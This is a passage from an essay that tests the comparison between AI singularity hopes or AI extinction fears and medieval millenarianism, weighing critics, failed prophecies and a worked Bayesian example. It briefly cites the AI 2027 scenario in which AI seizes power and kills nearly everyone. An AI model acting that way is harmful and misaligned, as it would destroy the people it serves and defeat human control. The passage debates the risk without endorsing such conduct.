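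Of these authors, Hughes makes the clearest use of Cohn. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes 2008), the chapter with the four biases, cites the 1970 edition of *The Pursuit of the Millennium* for Hughes's definition, and the 2012 article cites the book again. But this definition differs from Cohn's because it requires a redeemer and the destruction of the existing world, and Cohn's five conditions include neither. Geraci's 2010 article and the 2019 introduction do not cite Cohn, and the reading list in Crockford's entry omits him. Crockford says she uses "millenarianism" in a "looser sense", for any sudden change that people expect to perfect humanity or destroy it.

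### Kurzweil's forecast and Cohn's five conditions

Kurzweil's forecast is a good case for Cohn's stricter definition because it has both a date and a mechanism.

Kurzweil's singularity clearly meets the condition that salvation be total. He expected the merger with machines to end hunger, solve climate change and make death optional. He acknowledged that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, but Hughes still judged him "uniformly utopian". Not everyone who uses the word "singularity" is utopian. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised it in 1993, borrowed it from the physics of black holes to mean a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. Anyone who holds strictly to that meaning cannot know that life afterwards will be perfect.

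The forecast is also terrestrial in Cohn's sense, since a computer that runs an uploaded mind is a physical object in this world. This makes it awkward to combine Cohn with Geraci, whose case depends on cyberspace being like heaven. The more the singularity resembles an escape from the material world, the less it resembles the kingdom that Bockelson's followers expected at Münster. Geraci's two-stage reading reduces the conflict by putting an earthly paradise first.

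It is less clear that the salvation is collective, and Kurzweil's forecast meets this condition only in part. He thought that the singularity would change life for everyone, but that individuals would escape death through a technology. Hughes saw the early adopters as an elect and those left behind as the damned. Money and timing separate these groups, however, rather than belief, so a rich sceptic could upload even though a devout singularitarian who died in 2030 could not. Some other versions of the singularity come closer to Cohn's description. The futurist John Smart expects a "Global Brain" that links all people and machines, and compares it with the union with God that the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted.

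"Imminent" is harder to judge, because Cohn meant both soon and sudden. The Anabaptists of Münster expected the world to end by Easter, whereas Kurzweil's date of 2045 was forty years away when he published it in 2005. That is soon only in the sense that many readers could hope to live to see it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97. The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that most such predictions fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, and he suspected wishful thinking. But Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no such pattern when they examined a collection of dated AI predictions in 2012.

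Kurzweil presents the singularity as sudden, calling it "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he expects decades of ordinary engineering to lead up to it. That may be why Crockford classes the optimistic version as a form of postmillennialism, in which people bring about the new age through gradual work.

A forecast that something will happen soon can also be correct. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Geraci reports that Kurzweil answered such doubts by saying that the doubters saw history as linear when progress was exponential. Given what AI systems can do in 2026, "centuries" looks like a much worse forecast than Kurzweil's 2045.

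Kurzweil's forecast fails only the last condition, "miraculous". He expects chips, software and brain scans to bring about the singularity, with no supernatural help. His audience mostly agrees. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. The Mormon Transhumanist Association is an exception, since it sees transhumanism as the fulfilment of Mormon prophecy and treats science as one way of carrying out the resurrection. By Cohn's list, its members fit the name "millenarian" much better than Kurzweil does. Wessinger's wider definition can include him too.

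### The singularitarians' reply

Hughes says most singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a defence from Wikipedia's page on the movement, which he presumed a singularitarian had written. According to the defence, the singularity has some likeness to the Rapture, but the crucial differences include natural causes, "uncertainty of outcome", no privileges for insiders, no revenge on unbelievers and beliefs based on evidence. Hughes also quotes its claim that the outcome depends on what people do.

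In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted that there were at least apparent similarities to religious expectation, but said he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He had begun studying technology trends to work out when to bring his inventions to market.

His account of his motives may well be true, but his evidence matters more. Anyone can count transistors and see whether the trend continues. Gordon Moore said in 2015 that the growth he had described would level off within a decade or so. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an "intelligence explosion" was impossible. One of his reasons was that AI could only ever be specialised, a claim that general-purpose models have since made outdated. Another was that bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold back any system that improves itself, which is still a serious objection. People can settle such disputes by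 watching what happens to the technology, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation does not help them do so.

The reply works less well against the charge of fatalism. According to the Wikipedia defence, the singularity depends on human action, but Kurzweil insists that his trends have continued undisturbed through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes cites historians of technology who answer that Kurzweil leaves out the trends that stalled. A past trend can support a forecast, but it cannot rule out a war, ban or shortage that interrupts progress. In Kurzweil's theory, the Law of Accelerating Returns partly serves as providence, because it guarantees the ending whatever people do. Singularitarians who think the outcome is uncertain avoid this problem, though Hughes would then ask whether they believe only their small group can decide it.

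Yudkowsky accepted much of this kind of criticism. In his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult*, he argued that groups drift towards cultishness because their members are human, whether or not the cause is good. He thought it more useful to ask what a group was doing to resist the drift than whether it was a cult. Hughes's checklist serves the same purpose for individual judgement. A person could be right about the date of the singularity and still trust too readily that it will go well, or give too little thought to what governments could do about it.

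## Fear of AI catastrophe called an apocalyptic cult

The writers who compared the singularity with the millennium were mostly describing a hope. Since 2023, critics have used the same comparison to discredit the fear of extinction by AI. They call this fear "AI doom", and many of them want governments to ignore it.

### The charge from 2023 to 2026

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, had a financial stake in the regulation he was arguing against. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the "AI risk cult" had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". As evidence, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted his own examples in brackets. He put bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres next to the dramatic events that change the world, and "AI bans" again next to the purified world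 that follows. These insertions reverse the definition, in which believers expect dramatic events to bring about the new world, because the believers Andreessen describes want the events to "prevent AI".

He also made arguments that did not depend on the cult label. He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, so it cannot want to kill anyone. He complained that the believers could not name a test that would prove them wrong. He divided them into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition.

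In February 2026 Thelot made a calmer case using almost the same definition, credited to the historian Frederick Baumgartner. Thelot found six stages in millenarian stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who gets the machine to share human values. Thelot concluded that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

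Ben Landau-Taylor thought the religious parallel was weak. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), he wrote that Christian millenarians only "rhyme a little bit" with people who fear technology, because the millenarians expected Christ to bring a utopia. He compared AI doom with a series of predicted technological disasters that began after the First World War.

The charge spread much further in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems under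 human control, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10 percent not unreasonable.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026) compared the warning with earlier failed prophecies. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, suspected a "psy op".

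Two essayists also made the charge against the industry in November. The computer scientist Ben Recht described the doomsayers around him in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "millenarian death cult". In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argued that they were new in using charts and simulations, which give prophecy an air of objectivity. Kahn's (2026) *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* is more about Musk, Vinge and Bostrom than about people who want AI stopped. Kahn compared Musk, who had predicted that money would not matter in 2036, with a preacher who asks for tithes because the millennium is coming.

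Andreessen, Thelot, Landau-Taylor and Recht do not cite Cohn, and none of them tests the belief against his five conditions.

### Likeness of form

Each of Cohn's conditions describes a kind of salvation, and there is no salvation if AI kills everyone. The forecast is about this world, and a date within the decade is soon enough to count as imminent, but these similarities are superficial if it predicts only death. Read strictly, Cohn's definition excludes AI doom more clearly than it excludes Kurzweil's forecast.

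Critics can reply that people who fear AI often also have great hopes for it. Landau-Taylor describes Yudkowsky as believing that a superintelligent machine would exterminate humanity by default, but would create a permanent utopia if researchers aligned its goals with human ones on the first attempt. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI creates a paradise of sorts, curing most diseases and ending poverty, before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

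That improves the comparison, but the order of events is still wrong. The Anabaptists at Münster wanted the destruction of the wicked, which they believed would clear the way for the kingdom. Thelot writes that in the AI story, too, the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". But people who warn of extinction are trying to prevent the cataclysm, which they think would rule out paradise. Thelot gets the full sequence by combining the beliefs of two groups. The idea that the present is corrupt and the promise of escape from the body come mostly from people who want superintelligence, and the threat to humanity comes mostly from people who fear it.

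Some people hold both beliefs, particularly in the AI companies, and the comparison fits them better. The others fit Wessinger's "avertive" type, in which people expect a catastrophe that the right human response can prevent. But fitting this type is little evidence for or against a danger being real, since anyone who warns of an avoidable disaster has much the same outlook.

Andreessen's own forecast fits Cohn's list better than the one he attacked does. He promised every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and said that if machines replaced all human labour, the result would be a "material utopia". That future would be collective, terrestrial and close to total. It involves no supernatural help, and he gave no date, though he expected AI to accelerate "very quickly from here".

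Cohn's explanation of how movements arise also fits the AI case poorly. The followers he described had no secure place in society, and a disaster usually triggered their movements. Coxon had a well-paid profession and gave up company shares that were due to vest two months later. In July 2026, some 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow automated AI development. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, considers the end of the world an obsession of elites, while most people have bigger problems. But later historians found that well-placed clerics had spread much of the medieval prophecy, so the existence of well-paid believers is evidence against Cohn's theory of the rootless poor, but much weaker evidence against the wider comparison.

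The critics' best evidence concerns the community around the belief, the rationalists, a subculture that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes a ceremony in December 2025 at which nearly five hundred of them gathered in a Berkeley music hall, with a choir and liturgical readings, while the chandeliers went out one by one. Raymond Arnold, who founded the ceremony, calls himself something like a "village priest". Duncan also links members of a splinter sect to six deaths. The subculture thus has a prophet, rituals and a violent fringe, as did movements that Cohn studied.

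The sect is a serious matter, because someone who believes a few engineers are about to kill everybody has a motive for violence. But Cohn's crusaders and Anabaptists killed because their prophecy required them to cleanse the earth. The belief that AI will cause a catastrophe includes no such requirement, and the 1,400 employees were asking for regulation.

### Failed predictions

People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. Issues & Insights compared Coxon to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who forecast in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the following decade. The political scientist John Mueller lists further examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He quotes Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear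 war.

Landau-Taylor explains how such predictions keep going wrong. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are often right about that. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did burn cities in that war, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor thinks predictions of AI doom repeat the mistake of treating a possible catastrophe as an imminent one.

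Some of the predictions listed as failures have not failed yet. The editorial quotes a 2018 warning that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years", which sets a deadline for action but no date for extinction. Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027 was only six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had called it the most likely year. But *AI 2027* was referring to the year someone would build AI with general human abilities. The median estimates for that ran from 2028 to 2032, and the killing in the scenario comes in 2030.

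A larger problem is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The chances of AI doom look negligible if it belongs with the more than two hundred dated apocalypses that Thelot found on a Wikipedia list. Someone who fears AI can instead choose cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one, which make doom look more likely. A third class, warnings about the harm a new technology would do, has a mixed record. Landau-Taylor's own examples include smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which subsided after governments and industry acted, so warnings like these may later look like false alarms.

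How cases are selected also affects the class. Andreessen cited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology, but a list of false alarms cannot show what proportion of all alarms were false. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

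If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that every past prediction of it failed. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about the next extinction forecast. This removes one reason for confidence that the next forecast will fail, but it does not make extinction any more likely. The same reasoning does not excuse Ehrlich's failed forecasts of famine, because a famine leaves plenty of witnesses.

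Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check, and the science writer Philip Ball thinks they discredit the people who make them. He says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. That is a fair description of several earlier periods, when specialists wrongly thought they were close to general intelligence.

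More recently, forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general, gave an AI about a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores.

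That result weakens Landau-Taylor's complaint about the leap to "soon", at least for capabilities. But the forecast was about a mathematics competition, so it does not confirm doom. A person who expects extinction also has to show that very capable systems would pursue harmful goals, that people would fail to stop them, and that the systems could kill everyone. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but, as The Next Web reports, knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

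Recht is unimpressed by the forecasts that the doomsayers got right. He thinks *AI 2027* took its scenario from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies then received enormous sums to carry it out. Such scenarios, he writes, "are design documents, not forecasts". This is a good reason not to treat an accurate forecast as proof of special insight. But it also makes the danger harder to dismiss, because a plan with that much money behind it is more likely to come true than a prophecy. Recht agrees that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us".

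*AI and the American Millennial Imagination* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote from a conversation with William Benzon and which appeared on his blog, New Savanna, makes a related observation. The Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, could only wait for it, while some of the people who foretell what AI will do are also building it. Cohn's movements differ less sharply from AI forecasters in this respect, since the Anabaptists of Münster took up arms to prepare for Christ's return. But nothing they did could bring Christ back, whereas training a more capable model does bring more capable AI closer. The Millerites' failed prediction is therefore poor evidence about the date of something that engineers are working to build.

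### Why people believe it

Other critics try to explain the belief. Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) set out to show why people "get sucked into" the story of extinction, and described Coxon as "huffing the fumes" of that factory. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a social explanation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), arguing that Coxon had belonged to an "organized ideological group" before he joined either company and had chosen his moment with its help. The philosopher Émile Torres's description of AI development as a secular religion is also an accusation. According to SSRC's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), it means that people who claim to follow logic and science are in thrall to something like a faith.

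Any of these explanations could be right and AI could still be dangerous. Treating them as refutations is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from or why people believe it. Jacobs made this objection to Andreessen without using the term, writing that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs himself saw no plausible scenario in which it would.

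A warning's popularity has the same limited value as evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, against more than 100 million for Coxon's. By 2026, anger about data centres had prepared the public for bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. In the account of this process by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the claim need not be false.

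Motives matter more when a claim rests on testimony. Anyone can examine the steps of an argument Hubinger gives, but his 10 percent is a personal estimate, so a listener who relies on it has to ask how he arrived at it. Coxon's post was also largely testimony, since it reported what the people building AI believe. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that journalists rarely asked how the people making the technology arrived at their views and assumed that they must know best.

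The usual accusation of self-interest is weak against Coxon because he gave up his shares. His warning also led David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, to demand that Anthropic postpone its stock market listing. Ideological commitment of the kind Goertzel describes is a more plausible motive, though people also form commitments because they find an argument convincing.

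Where a belief came from can still be evidence about whether it is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, then learns that the people warning about it resemble a millenarian movement. Suppose such a movement would appear in 60 percent of cases where the danger was real and 80 percent of cases where it was not. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 are dangerous, and 60 of those contain the movement. The other 900 are safe, and 720 of those contain it. Of the 780 worlds with a movement, 60 are dangerous, so the estimate falls to about 7.7 percent.

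If the movement appeared in only 20 percent of the dangerous worlds, then 20 of the 740 worlds with a movement would be dangerous, and the estimate would fall to about 2.7 percent. If the movement were equally likely in both kinds of world, the estimate would not change.

The dispute is therefore about how people would behave if the danger were real. Anyone who favors the larger reduction must think that a real danger would mostly produce sober warnings from unconnected experts. The other side can reply that frightened people gather, find leaders and make urgent demands whether or not they are right. Duncan's claim that the loudest warnings come from one subculture supports the larger reduction, but Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names in mainstream machine-learning research, have given similar warnings, which supports the smaller one. Anyone who considered failed doomsday prophecies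 when arriving at the original 10 percent has already counted some of this evidence and should not count it again.
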